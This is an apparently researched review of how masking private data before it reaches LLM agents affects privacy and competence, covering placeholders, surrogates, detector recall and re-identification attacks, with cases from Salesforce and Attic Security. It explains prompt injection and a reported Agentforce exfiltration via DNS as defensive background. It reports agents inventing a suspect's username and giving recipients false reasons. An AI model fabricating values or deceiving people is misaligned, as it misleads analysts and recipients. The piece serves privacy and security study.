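# How hiding context from an AI agent changes its competence and its inferences

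## What is hidden from an agent, and how it is put back

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools attached, such as a calendar, a mailbox, a database or a web browser. The model itself only reads and writes text. To search the mailbox, for example, it writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software then runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives a short definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

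Apart from its training, the model has only that running text to work from. Anyone who edits the text before it reaches the model therefore decides what information the model has about the current case. A clinic, for example, may replace patients' names with labels before sending a message. Masking is the general term for any such replacement or removal.

### Who must stay ignorant

Most masking is done to protect privacy. The model usually runs on the computers of another company, the provider, and every message sent there leaves copies behind. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists copies in the provider's systems, the sender's own application logs, and the traces that engineers keep for debugging. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) guards against a provider that runs the model correctly but may log, keep and analyse whatever it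 receives, and may try to link one session to the next. The aim is to hide the data from the provider, and the data is hidden from the model only because the model runs on the provider's machines. The user holds the table that pairs each replacement with its true value. The tools may well receive the real data, since a clinic's calendar is of little use without the patients' names.

Security calls for a different arrangement, because the danger is text written by a stranger. An agent summarising an inbox may read an email containing the words "delete all of my emails" and treat them as an order from its owner, a problem called prompt injection. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. One reads the email but has no tools. The other can call tools but sees only a name, `$VAR1`, in place of the email's text. Ordinary software,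 called the Controller, holds the values and passes them around.

To prevent injection, only the planner, the model that has the tools and decides which to call next, must not see the untrusted text. This doesn't keep the text private from the provider, which may read everything because the planner and the model that reads the text can both run on its machines. A privacy filter, in turn, doesn't prevent injection, because an email with every name masked can still carry an attacker's instruction.

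The remaining purpose is control, where the operator doesn't want the model to know something because of what it might do with the knowledge or help others to do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data itself. The operator never gives the hidden facts back to such a model, because doing so would undo the safeguard.

### Forms of masking

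The forms are easiest to compare on one sentence. The people in it are invented.

| Form | What the model receives | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helen Marsh of Whitby asked us to text her sister Ruth Marsh on 07700 900142. | Everything | Nothing |
| Redaction | [REDACTED] of [REDACTED] asked us to text her sister [REDACTED] on [REDACTED]. | The frame of the sentence | The kind of each item; the difference between Helen and Ruth |
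| Generalisation | A patient in a seaside town asked us to text her sister on a mobile number. | Broad meaning | Exact values; the difference between two patients from two seaside towns |
| Placeholder | [PERSON_1] of [CITY_1] asked us to text her sister [PERSON_2] on [PHONE_1]. | The kind of each item; who is who | Format; whatever a name or a town suggests |
| Surrogate | Joan Pryce of Ludlow asked us to text her sister Carol Pryce on 07700 900863. | Format; who is who; natural wording | The truth of the values, and sometimes their fit with the rest of the text |
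| Hidden variable | `$VAR1` | The exact value, ready to pass to another tool | All meaning, as far as the planner is concerned |

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) also lists two in-between forms: partial masking, which turns "London" into "Lo\*\*\*\*", and a fixed random string such as "Xj92Lp". Some tools use a third, a label without a number. OpenAI introduced its Privacy Filter, a small masking model released in April 2026, with a sample email in which the sender and the recipient both become [PRIVATE_PERSON]. A model reading this can tell that people are involved, but the labels don't distinguish one from the other.

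Yashwant and colleagues number their placeholders, giving each distinct value its own number, so that a model reading a job application can still tell the applicant from the referee. But they assign the numbers by spelling, so "Andre Kowalczyk" and a later "Andre" get different numbers, and one man appears to be two people.

A placeholder such as [PHONE_1] also fails any check that expects the format of a phone number. Surrogates avoid this problem. *Veil-Then-Reveal* encrypts the digits of a phone number and leaves the spaces and dashes in place. It draws false names from lists of the same type, and draws again if a name already stands for somebody else. It can also shift every date in a document by the same number of days, which preserves their order and the gaps between them. However, it excludes shifts that would keep the weekday, so a Thursday in the original becomes some other day in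 the text that the model reads. An agent that books appointments would reason about the wrong day without noticing.

Surrogates generally cause trouble because they look true. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub, 2023) gives the example of a text about an American president whose name is replaced with John Smith. No president had that name, so the sentence conflicts with what the model has learned elsewhere. In the table, Helen has moved from the coast to Ludlow, which is inland, so any later mention of the harbour would be inconsistent.

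Pseudonymisation consistently replaces values with placeholders or surrogates and stores a table so that the change can be reversed. Redaction cannot be reversed this way, because if an answer comes back with four identical marks, software cannot tell from the marks which value belongs where.

### One appointment, from email to reply

The round trip is the whole process of detecting and replacing values, running the model, and putting the true values back. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes it for a lawyer or clinician who sends out a document and gets an answer back. The mapping between the true values and their replacements stays on the user's machine, where the user's software restores the values. An agent complicates this because it also acts during the round trip. Suppose a clinic's agent receives this email.

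> Dear surgery, my knee has swollen up again, which is no good for a lighthouse keeper. Could Dr Osei see me on Thursday after three? Please text my sister Ruth Marsh on 07700 900142 to confirm, as I get no signal. Helen Marsh, born 4 June 1961

A detector on the clinic's own computer finds the sensitive items. The masking software replaces them, writes each pair into its table, and sends the provider this:

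> Dear surgery, my knee has swollen up again, which is no good for a lighthouse keeper. Could Dr [PERSON_1] see me on Thursday after three? Please text my sister [PERSON_2] on [PHONE_1] to confirm, as I get no signal. [PERSON_3], born [DATE_OF_BIRTH_1]

The model asks the calendar for free times. The calendar's answer contains the name Osei, so the clinic's software masks that too, with the same label as before, and passes on that Dr [PERSON_1] is free at 15:20. The model then writes a tool call:

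```
book_appointment(patient="[PERSON_3]", born="[DATE_OF_BIRTH_1]",
                 doctor="Dr [PERSON_1]", day="Thursday", time="15:20")
```

A calendar cannot book a placeholder. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes the step that solves this, using customer records on their way from a spreadsheet to a sales database: the client, meaning the software that connects the model to its tools, intercepts the call and looks up the real values. The clinic's calendar therefore receives:

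```
book_appointment(patient="Helen Marsh", born="4 June 1961",
                 doctor="Dr Osei", day="Thursday", time="15:20")
```

A similar call sends the text message to Ruth. Last, the model drafts a reply to [PERSON_3], the software restores the names, and Helen reads:

> Dear Helen Marsh, Dr Osei will see you on Thursday at 15:20. We have texted Ruth Marsh to confirm.

This can go wrong in three places, the first of which is the detector. Fixed patterns catch a phone number in its usual form but may miss one that Helen has spelled out in words. If the clinic knows that it is dealing with Helen Marsh, it can search the text for that exact name, as Yashwant and colleagues do, but it doesn't know about Ruth in advance. If the detector misses Ruth's name, the appointment still goes ahead as normal, so nobody at the clinic has any reason to check. The opposite mistake, over-redaction,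 is easier to notice. In OpenAI's sample email announcing a product launch, the filter hides the launch date along with the names. If the clinic's detector had hidden "Thursday" in the same way, the agent would have had no day to book.

Masked text may leave the model with too much information or too little. Few people keep lighthouses, so anyone who knows the district could probably name this keeper. Working out which real person a masked text is about is called re-identification, and working out a hidden fact, such as Helen's age or town, is called attribute inference. Elmahallawy and colleagues state that their method does not prevent inference from context. There would be too little information if, for example, the clinic sent everyone over sixty with a swollen joint to a nurse first, because the model would need the birth date and has only [DATE_OF_BIRTH_1]. A planner that works with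 hidden variables has this problem more severely, since it cannot read the email at all.

The restorer runs last. Models sometimes drop a bracket from a placeholder or change its wording, and then a strict search for the original label finds nothing. They also write placeholders that nobody issued, such as a [PERSON_4] with no entry in the table. Beskorovainyi counts these separately because no tool can restore them. Sometimes the right name comes back in the wrong form, a particular problem in Russian, where surname endings change with grammatical case. And if the model confuses [PERSON_2] with [PERSON_3], the software will insert the wrong name and book Ruth for Helen's knee appointment. An error like this, where the result looks normal and nothing warns the user, is called a silent error.

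### What identifies a person, and how much a detector finds

Helen's full name is a direct identifier, and the lighthouse is a quasi-identifier. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) defines a direct identifier as a value unique to one person that can reveal their identity by itself, such as a full name, mobile number or bank account. A quasi-identifier, such as a birth date, gender, employer, city or personal acquaintance, can do so only in combination with others. The paper cites an estimate that gender, birth date and postcode together single out between 63 and 87 per cent of the US population.

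There is no complete list of quasi-identifiers. OpenAI's filter looks for eight categories, including people, addresses, dates and account numbers, but not occupation. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that European rules treat text without its direct identifiers as pseudonymous, and privacy law still applies to it. Text counts as anonymous only if nobody could reasonably identify the person from it, directly or indirectly.

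The usual measure of a masking tool is detector recall, the share of sensitive items that it finds. Helen's email contains five items that the clinic wants to hide, so a detector that finds four has a recall of 80 per cent, whether it misses her full name or her birth date. Krčo and colleagues object that recall gives every item equal weight, although some reveal far more than others. Pilán and colleagues count the two kinds of identifier separately for a similar reason. They also count an item as hidden only if the tool has masked every mention of it, because a reader can still see a name that was removed from the greeting but left in the signature.

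Recall per item also overstates how well a tool protects long documents. If a detector has a 99 per cent chance of finding each item, independently of the others, its chance of finding all the items in a document that contains thirty is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent. Roughly one such document in four would leak something. The true figure will differ because real misses tend to cluster, but Beskorovainyi makes the same point about length and therefore reports leaks per document alongside recall.

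### Where views differ

Much of the disagreement is about what an agent needs in order to work. A booking seems to depend on who is who and hardly at all on their names, which suggests that good placeholders do little harm. But some tasks need the hidden value itself, as when the birth date decides whether Helen should see a nurse before the doctor. It is unclear how often this happens in real work, and whether a stronger model copes better because it can fill the gaps or worse because it was making more use of the details.

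An attacker would also try to fill the gaps. If a capable model can identify Helen Marsh from a mention of a lighthouse, a detector with perfect recall protects her less than its score suggests. It therefore matters whether secrets leak mainly through names the detector misses or through text that everyone agreed to leave in. The same ability also affects control, where people dispute whether withholding facts from a model can restrain it at all once it can infer them.

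## The case that masking protects data and leaves the agent able to work

People who build masking tools start with the information a task uses. The clinic's agent has to distinguish the patient from the person it should text, but it doesn't need their real names. If a tool replaced Helen and Ruth Marsh with Joan and Carol Pryce, the agent would do the same work, and the provider's logs would describe a fictitious patient.

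Dates allow a fairly clean test of this idea, because most questions about dates concern the gaps between them. Elmahallawy and colleagues found that hiding the true dates barely affected the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as long as the gaps were preserved. They tested it on 97 chatbot conversations with two dates in each. When they encrypted each date separately, the two dates kept their order only 53.6 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and none of the dates the model calculated were correct after restoration. When they instead moved both dates, and the stated date of "today", by the same number of days, the order was always right and 97.9 per cent of the calculated dates were correct.

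Masking can even improve an agent's work. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency that answers questions using old tickets. Its answers got better after its builders replaced names, project codes and other identifiers in the tickets with placeholders. Before the change, the model had sometimes copied a past client's real values into a new answer. Afterward, it wrote a template for the user to fill in.

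Some steps need the real value, so builders run those steps on the user's side. *AOHP* (2026), a design for agents built into an operating system, keeps private values in a local vault. For a payment card, for example, the agent receives only a placeholder and calls a trusted program to check, compare or format the number. Similarly, a program at the clinic could work out whether Helen is over sixty and return only yes or no to the model.

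Jathanna (2026) argues in *SurrogateShield* that a randomly drawn surrogate has no statistical relation to the true value, so a larger model is no better than a small one at recovering the value from it. In a trial on 100 messages, Claude Haiku was told that values had been masked and which kinds. It recovered none of 196 values from text with surrogates, and three from text with placeholders. The argument holds for the surrogate itself, but it doesn't cover identifying details in the rest of the message, such as Helen's lighthouse. The trial was also unlikely to expose that weakness, because Claude Sonnet wrote the test messages about invented people, so there was no real person for an attacker to identify.

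### How a secret key picks the false name

A patient's name must get the same surrogate each time, or one patient will look like two. A keyed hash is one way to ensure this. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. A plain hash isn't enough to protect names, because an attacker could hash every name in a phone book and see which number matches. A keyed hash, such as the widely used HMAC-SHA256, mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker without the key can't repeat it.

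The software then uses the number to pick from a list of false names. In simplified form, Elmahallawy and colleagues calculate:

```
position = HMAC(key, type + attempt + true name) mod length of list
```

"Mod" means the remainder after division. If the list holds 5,000 names and the remainder for "helen marsh" is 1,203, Helen gets the name at position 1,203. If that name is already assigned to someone else, the attempt number goes up by one. The hash can't be reversed, so the user's machine still needs a table to restore the true names. The software also derives a new key for each session, so Helen gets a different false name next time and the provider can't link her sessions by name.

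### Detectors as products

Masking can't protect a name that the detector misses. Builders answer that good detectors are now small enough to run on the user's own machine. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone may download and adapt, runs on a laptop or in a web browser. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them on each token, a small piece of text. It labels the whole input in one pass rather than generating text, and a further step joins the labels into complete names and addresses. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally and reports a recall of 98 per cent on a large set of synthetic texts.

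That figure depends heavily on the text. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report that the filter found 92 per cent of phone numbers when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before the digits, but only 32 per cent without any hint. In an outside test, *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a tool misses items and when it flags harmless ones. The filter scored 0.855 on synthetic personal data and 0.464 on synthetic medical questions, well ahead of Microsoft's older tool Presidio on both. The medical score was low mainly because the filter hid harmless text, as it still found 82 per cent of the items it should have hidden.

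*Opami founder says 'your business is none of AI's business'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Lisbon company Opami launched a masking model on 2 December 2026 that missed 8.3 per cent of the private details in the company's own benchmark, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed 63.9 per cent. Opami's founder built the benchmark and ran every test, though anyone can now rerun it. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark counts the names of organisations as private, and Privacy Filter has no category for them. Because tests differ in what they count as private, a buyer learns little from a single recall figure. OpenAI also warns that its filter is not an anonymisation tool. Fine-tuning can improve the filter: de Bourcy and colleagues raised its F1 on one set of medical and legal questions from 0.545 to 0.962 using a tenth of that set's training examples.

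### Fifteen detectors and three attacks

Studies usually test detection, usefulness and resistance to attack on different texts, which makes it hard to say what a given amount of protection costs. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, measured all three on the same documents. They used fifteen detectors, ranging from fixed rules to eight language models, and four collections:

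- 400 German cardiology letters, into which they had inserted invented identifiers
- 1,268 court judgments, the ones that Pilán and colleagues annotated
- 5,994 news items and other documents in English, Chinese and Arabic
- 58,636 emails from the failed energy company Enron

They prepared three versions of each document: the original, one with surrogates chosen by a keyed hash, and one with unnumbered type labels such as [PERSON]. Both masked versions replaced the same stretches of text, so any difference between them comes from the form of masking. Unlike Elmahallawy and colleagues, they kept each surrogate the same across a whole collection. This lets a researcher follow one patient through several letters, but it might help an attacker do the same.

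For the attacks on names, they combined thirteen of the detectors and masked whatever any one of them flagged. This found 99.98 per cent of the tokens in mentions of people in the letters and 99.06 per cent in the emails. It also changed 13 per cent of the harmless text in the letters and 38 per cent in the emails.

One attack compared how often false surnames appeared with how common real surnames are, since the most common false surname might stand for the most common real one. With a public list of name frequencies, this attack identified nobody in any collection. The few names the attacker got right were ones the detectors had missed and left unmasked.

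Another attack tried to link people across documents. It described each person by the words that tend to appear around their name, then compared a masked mention with the descriptions of 3,697 people in the emails. It ranked the right person first 71.98 per cent of the time on the original emails and 0.93 per cent after masking, or 3.94 per cent when the attacker could train on labelled examples. Both masked rates are far above the 0.03 per cent expected from guessing, but masking removed most of the risk. The medical letters are weak evidence about masking because the attack succeeded only 2.73 per cent of the time on the originals, where more than half of the patients appear just once. After masking, its success rate was zero, or 0.71 per cent with labelled examples.

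The researchers then weakened the detection on purpose, by requiring several detectors to agree before anything was masked.

| Masking rule for the emails | Recall for people | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | none | 71.98% |
| Any one of thirteen detectors | 99.06% | 0.93% |
| Two detectors must agree | 83.10% | 5.09% |
| All detectors must agree | 4.43% | 25.51% |

The researchers had expected better detection to make the frequency attack easier, by giving it more surrogates to count, but they found no sign of this. In a plain-language article with the same title as the study, Maier (2026) writes that "the leak is the identifier you failed to find." Organisations should therefore spend their money on improving recall rather than on cleverer replacements.

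The table supports this, though not quite as firmly as the slogan suggests. Requiring stricter agreement between detectors also leaves more ordinary words unmasked, and the linkage attack uses those words, so missed names may explain only part of the rise.

A third attack in the same study counts against the slogan. Maier and colleagues gave the language model gpt-oss-120B one masked mention and ten candidate names. When surrogates (false names) replaced the real names in the court judgments, the model picked the right name 11 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. With placeholders (blank labels), it was right 34 per cent of the time in the judgments and 63 per cent in the news collection. The detectors had found nearly all the names in the judgments, so missed names can hardly explain the result there. The researchers attribute it to the model remembering the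 public texts from its training, with surrogates interfering with recall more than placeholders do. They don't count this interference as real protection, because an attacker who knows the method can turn the surrogates back into placeholders.

The gpt-oss-120B test used a reasoning model, but it gave the model a shortlist and included no web search. Jathanna's trial with Claude Haiku also included no web search, so neither result covers an agent that looks people up online.

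### How much usefulness survives

To measure usefulness, Maier and colleagues ran existing models on the original and masked versions. The score for extracting medicine names from the German letters was 0.371 on the original text and 0.364 with surrogates, a difference that could be due to chance. The score for sorting passages by the section of the letter they came from was 0.749 on the original text, and it fell by 0.072 with surrogates but only 0.038 with placeholders. They conclude that surrogates preserve usefulness at the level of single words, and placeholders at the level of the document.

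The evidence on single words is weaker than it appears. A model that tags names agreed with its own earlier output at 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders, but the gap arises mostly because the model never treats [PERSON] as a name. The medicine result comes from a cautious rule that masked an item only if at least eight of the fifteen detectors flagged it. When any one detector was enough, the score fell to 0.346, a small but statistically reliable loss. No single setting therefore gave both the best figure for usefulness and the best figures for privacy. The choice of setting also mattered more than the choice between surrogates and placeholders.

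Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) report similarly small losses in *Redakto*, which presents an open tool of the same name for masking text before it goes to a language model. The tool's detectors reach an F1 of about 0.95 on German emails and legal texts, but score lower on a small clinical collection. To test whether masked text stays useful, the researchers trained classifiers on original judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, then used them to predict from masked judgments whether the court had found a violation. The best classifier scored 0.86 on the originals, 0.86 when each private item was replaced by a label giving its type, and 0.84 when every item was replaced by the same mark. The judgments contained 86 private items on average, and the gap was about the same in those with the most. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) likewise found that neither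 surrogates nor redaction affected the classification of diagnoses.

Names should hardly matter in these tasks, because a court's reasoning fills pages and a classifier can ignore the applicant's name. But an agent has to keep track of people, and the keyed surrogates had a fault that matters much more for this than for classification. The software of Maier and colleagues treats "Dr. Weber" and "weber" as one person but "Weber" and "Kay Weber" as two. In the emails, 37.7 per cent of people received different surrogates in different documents. An agent searching a mailbox for everything from one of these people would miss part of it.

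### Masking across a conversation

Many tools mask each message separately, although people often reveal who they are a little at a time. In *CAMP*, Panjwani (2026) proposes keeping a running score for the whole conversation. Each kind of detail has a weight, such as 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a place and 0.3 for an employer. Every other kind of detail in the conversation raises that weight by 30 per cent of its original value. A name and a place together score (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3, or 1.43. Adding an employer brings the total to (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3) × 1.6, or 2.24, which passes the usual threshold of 2. CAMP then replaces the details throughout the history with surrogates and restores the true values in the replies.

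Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between three and six kinds of personal detail reached the model in the comparison condition, and none did with CAMP. But the zero can only apply after the threshold. Before that, CAMP blocks a few items, such as card numbers, and sends the rest as written, so the provider's logs already hold the early messages. An operator could avoid this by replacing each detail as it arrives, since CAMP already uses Presidio to find them. Panjwani calls the replies coherent but did not score them, and did not test CAMP against an attacker.

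### Tests on agents

Most of this evidence comes from single answers or classifiers, and Elmahallawy and colleagues explicitly exclude tool calls from their tests. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) does test agents, which operate a phone by reading its screen. Its method recognises a value that reappears in a different form, whereas earlier tools matched only identical text. With all four planners tested, it had the highest or joint highest success rate of the masking methods. This shows that better tracking of values helps, but comparing masking methods with each other doesn't measure how much ability an agent loses through masking.

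*BodhiPromptShield* (2026) reports on 200 tasks in which an agent had to act without revealing somebody's secret. When placeholders hid the person's name, the agent still produced an action in every task, and its helpfulness averaged 2.21 out of 3. It could no longer reveal the name, but it still told others what the person had done.

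## The case that agents need the real data

A chatbot can write a good letter to a placeholder such as [PERSON_1], but an agent also has to search with the name, compare it with other names and pass it to tools. *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that an agent can no longer do these things reliably once a person's label changes from one step to the next.

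Human support staff run into the same difficulty when Zendesk's software hides customers' details from them. According to Zendesk's *Data Masking Production EAP Disclosures and Degradations*, they can't look up a customer by name, email or phone number to add them to a conversation, and they can't manage organisations' records because they can't tell the organisations apart.

Using consistent placeholders and restoring the real values in tool calls solves part of this problem for an agent. The objection is stronger when a task depends on what a value means. An agent that sees [CITY_1] and [CITY_2] can tell that two patients live in different towns, but not whether they live close enough to share a taxi to the hospital.

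### Salesforce switches masking off

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer and sales records, and Agentforce is its platform for building agents that work with those records. The company's simpler AI features, such as drafting replies for support staff, send text to outside models through a masking layer. This layer hides text that matches certain patterns, such as social security numbers, and data from database fields that a Salesforce customer has marked as sensitive. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains why the company turned the layer off for Agentforce, apparently in 2024, while keeping it for the simpler features.

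Salesforce gives three reasons: masking added delay, it interfered with the planner and its actions, and many customers reported less accurate answers when it was on. In its example, a user asks the agent to find accounts similar to a given one, which the agent can't do without knowing what that account is like.

Other Salesforce documents describe more specific problems with data masking. In *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, a user asks for help downloading the Amazon app. The software hides "Amazon" because it is a company name, so the model can't tell which app the user wants. In another example, the software hides a ten-digit order number because it looks like an American phone number. Salesforce also tells developers that every model can read at most 65,536 tokens while masking is on, even if it could otherwise read more. An agent would reach that limit sooner than a chatbot,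 since each tool result adds to what it has to read.

Salesforce relies on contracts and access controls instead of masking. The model providers agree not to keep customers' data or train on it, and each customer sets rules for what its agents may see and do. Salesforce also announced plans to run Claude models inside its own protected network. These measures limit what the provider can do with the data, but an outsider who manipulates the agent is a separate danger. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported on weaknesses that let attackers use prompt injection to get customer records and send them out through DNS, the system that computers use to look up web addresses. Masking might not have prevented this either, because software that restores real values in the agent's tool calls could also restore them in a call planted by an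 attacker.

The policy has not changed since. Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025) confirms that masking is off and gives the agents' performance and accuracy as the reason. Atlan, which sells data-management software, cites Salesforce help pages from 2026 in its *Agentforce Data Governance*. According to those pages, masking remains off for agents, including for any prompt template an agent calls. Atlan adds that Salesforce's data platform can still hide sensitive fields when someone queries them, depending on the access rules. An agent therefore sees real values, but only in the fields those rules let it access. Salesforce is also giving agents more live data through a plugin, launched in August 2026, that lets sellers and agents work with current sales records from within Claude (Salesforce, 2026).

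Salesforce had promoted masking as a central part of its privacy protection, so it presumably had a strong reason to drop it. But it has published no accuracy figures, and outsiders can't tell how much accuracy was lost without a comparison of masked and unmasked runs. It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from this particular software. Salesforce's descriptions differ on whether it inserted realistic surrogates or numbered placeholders, which cause different kinds of errors.

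Some of Salesforce's competitors do mask the data their agents receive. Snyder, who works for the business software company ServiceNow, wrote in August 2025 that the company's masking covers AI agents as well as simpler features, and recommended realistic false values where the model needs context. ServiceNow's *Exploring Data Privacy for Now Assist*, updated in March 2026, still describes masking with restoration. UiPath, which sells automation software, replaces personal data with numbered placeholders for autonomous agents and states that this does not degrade the model's performance. Like Salesforce's account, this is a vendor's claim and doesn't settle the matter.

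### A security agent that invented a suspect

Attic Security's *Why LLMs Hate Fake Data* describes what went wrong in much more detail. Attic built an agent on Claude to examine alerts from Microsoft's security products. For each alert, the agent fetches the login records, writes database queries to investigate and gives a human analyst a report. The records contain clients' usernames, internet addresses and domain names, which Attic didn't want to send to an outside company. It tried open models it could run itself, but none came close to Claude Opus at this work. So it put a proxy program between the agent and Anthropic to mask outgoing text and restore the original values in the answers.

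The first version replaced each email address with a tag such as [User_Email_1]. Claude then had to write queries that searched for the tag, which doesn't look like a username in real code. It replaced the tag with a realistic username, `sarah.kowalski`, and began searching the logs for a user who didn't exist. According to Attic, a model trained on real code tends to "correct" text that looks wrong.

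Attic next tried realistic false email addresses. Claude recognised the format and sensibly searched for only the part before the @ sign, such as `john.smith`. The proxy matched only whole addresses, so it didn't restore the real name, and the queries found nothing. An empty result could easily mislead an analyst, because it looks the same as the result for a user who has done nothing suspicious. Attic fixed this by storing the short username in the table alongside the full address.

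The queries now worked, but Claude had lost much of what it needed to judge an alert. If a user logs in from the Netherlands and then from Russia too soon afterward to have made the journey, somebody has probably stolen the password. Analysts call this impossible travel. The proxy had replaced the two internet addresses with 198.51.100.1 and 198.51.100.2, which didn't show that the logins came from different countries. It had also changed domains such as `miicrosoft.com`, where the extra "i" shows that the domain is fake, into names like `domain-external-005.net`. The company's own domains received the same kind of name, so Claude couldn't tell colleagues from outsiders.

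Meanwhile, the proxy was hiding a great deal that wasn't sensitive. In the first session Attic measured, 65 of the 79 replacements were false alarms. Most software permissions in Microsoft's systems have names with dots in them, such as `Mail.ReadWrite`, and the proxy treated them as web domains. Attic added rules for recognising such names and a list of more than 8,000 technical terms to leave alone, which almost eliminated the false alarms.

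Most of this is evidence of bad masking rather than of a need for real data, because Attic fixed the invented user, the failed searches and the false alarms without revealing the true values. Impossible travel and look-alike domains are better evidence for the practitioners' case, because the proxy had removed the information needed to judge them.

### Keeping part of the truth

Attic responded by using surrogates that keep some properties of the values they replace. The third version of the proxy looks up which network an internet address belongs to and chooses another address from the same network. In Attic's example, 95.216.246.66 becomes 95.216.201.14. Both belong to the hosting company Hetzner, so Claude can still see that the login came from a rented server. The proxy also replaces an address in Germany with another in Germany. For domains, the false name now shows whether the real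 one belongs to the client, a known partner or somebody else.

The details that a surrogate keeps to help Claude also help anyone trying to recover the secret. An internet address of this type is four numbers, each from 0 to 255, so there are about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Because the surrogate keeps the first two numbers, someone who knows how the proxy works has only 65,536 addresses left to consider. More generally, if one candidate in a hundred has some property, a surrogate that keeps the property makes the list of candidates a hundred times shorter. An address at a large hosting company could belong to any of its many customers, but if the address came from a small firm's own network, the network alone could identify the firm.

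Using a real address as a surrogate carries a further risk. The surrogate 95.216.201.14 may belong to another Hetzner customer, and if the proxy failed to restore the original address, the analyst could investigate an innocent party. The earlier version didn't have this problem because 198.51.100.1 comes from a range reserved for examples in documentation.

Look-alike domains are harder to handle this way. The warning sign in `miicrosoft.com` is its spelling, and a surrogate that kept the spelling would hide almost nothing. Attic lets users turn off the masking of domains separately, which restores the clue but exposes the real domain. The proxy could instead compare each domain with a list of well-known ones and tell Claude only that this one is a single letter away from a famous name, but somebody would have to think of that check in advance. Perhaps the strongest reason to give a capable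 model real data is that it can use details the designers of the masking never considered, as Claude does when it notices the extra "i" without being asked to look for it.

Attic doesn't report how often the agent's conclusions were right with and without the proxy, so the case shows how masking can fail but not how much of the agent's ability the final version of the proxy preserves. Attic describes the proxy as a safety net and advises using a local model wherever one is good enough.

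### Choosing what to leave in

If the damage comes from hiding details the answer depends on, software could try to identify those details. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (Serenari and Lee, 2025) presents LOPSIDED, a tool that does this for chatbots. A request to write a stern email to Jessica works equally well if her name is changed to Kate, but a question about Chicago's population gets the wrong answer if the city is changed to Los Angeles.

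To find out how common each case is, three graduate students labelled the named items in 866 real opening messages to ChatGPT. They counted an item as relevant if replacing it would change the meaning of the message or noticeably harm the answer. The students agreed about 75 per cent of the time and settled disagreements by majority vote.

| Type of item | Relevant to the answer | Safe to replace |
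|---|---|---|
| Person | 228 | 363 |
| Organisation | 160 | 54 |
| City or country | 267 | 23 |
| All types, including some rarer ones | 748 | 447 |

People's names were safe to replace in most cases, which fits the view of those who build masking tools. Places and organisations usually weren't.

LOPSIDED is a small model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on examples written by GPT-4o. It runs on the user's machine, replaces only the items it classifies as irrelevant, and restores them in the reply. It wrongly replaced a fifth as many relevant items as a tool that tries to replace everything, but it missed more of the items it should have hidden (8 per cent against 3). GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, scored the answers produced with LOPSIDED at 9.19 on average, close to the 9.32 for answers to unmasked messages. Microsoft's Presidio, set up to restore what it replaced, scored 7.29.

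The privacy figure is more lenient than it looks, because sending a relevant item to the provider unmasked doesn't count as an error. A system with a perfect score would still send 748 of the 1,195 items, or 63 per cent, unmasked. Many of these may be harmless, such as "Chicago" in a question about the city's population, but an item is left in whenever the answer needs it, and the answer may well need something private.

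Choosing a similar replacement doesn't always avoid the problem. For a question about the weather in Palo Alto, Serenari and Lee suggest asking the model about nearby San Jose and changing the name back in the answer. The user then sees San Jose's weather labeled as Palo Alto's. It will often be close enough, but when it isn't, the user gets a wrong answer with nothing to indicate the error.

Choosing which private details to hide is also harder with an agent than with a chatbot. LOPSIDED receives the question and the private details in the same message, so it can check the details against the question. An agent may fetch a record three steps before it becomes clear which field matters. Serenari and Lee tested only opening messages, so their results don't show whether a small local model could predict which fields an agent will need.

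### A false reason that does the same job

Sometimes a task needs only a substitute that serves the same purpose as the truth. In an example from *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an employee wants time off for a job interview without telling the manager why. The employee's agent could leave out the reason, give a vague one, or write that the employee is attending a training session. The manager can plan cover equally well with the false reason. The study tests which kinds of substitute still let the task succeed. It can't show how well an agent works when the truth is hidden from it, because the agent in the study knows the truth and hides it from the recipient.

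Xiao and colleagues ran 792 such scenarios with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the agent's first reply, another model played the recipient and asked two ordinary follow-up questions. An attacker model then read the conversation and guessed the private facts. An exact guess scored 1 and a guess in the right category scored 0.5. Judge models also rated how well the replies achieved the user's goal and satisfied the recipient. The combined score multiplies that rating by the share of private information that stayed hidden.

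| What the agent did with the private fact | Average leakage | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 6.2 points | 0.694 |
| Left it out | 0.16 | 8.3 points | 0.730 |
| Gave a broader category | 0.24 | 11.8 points | 0.664 |
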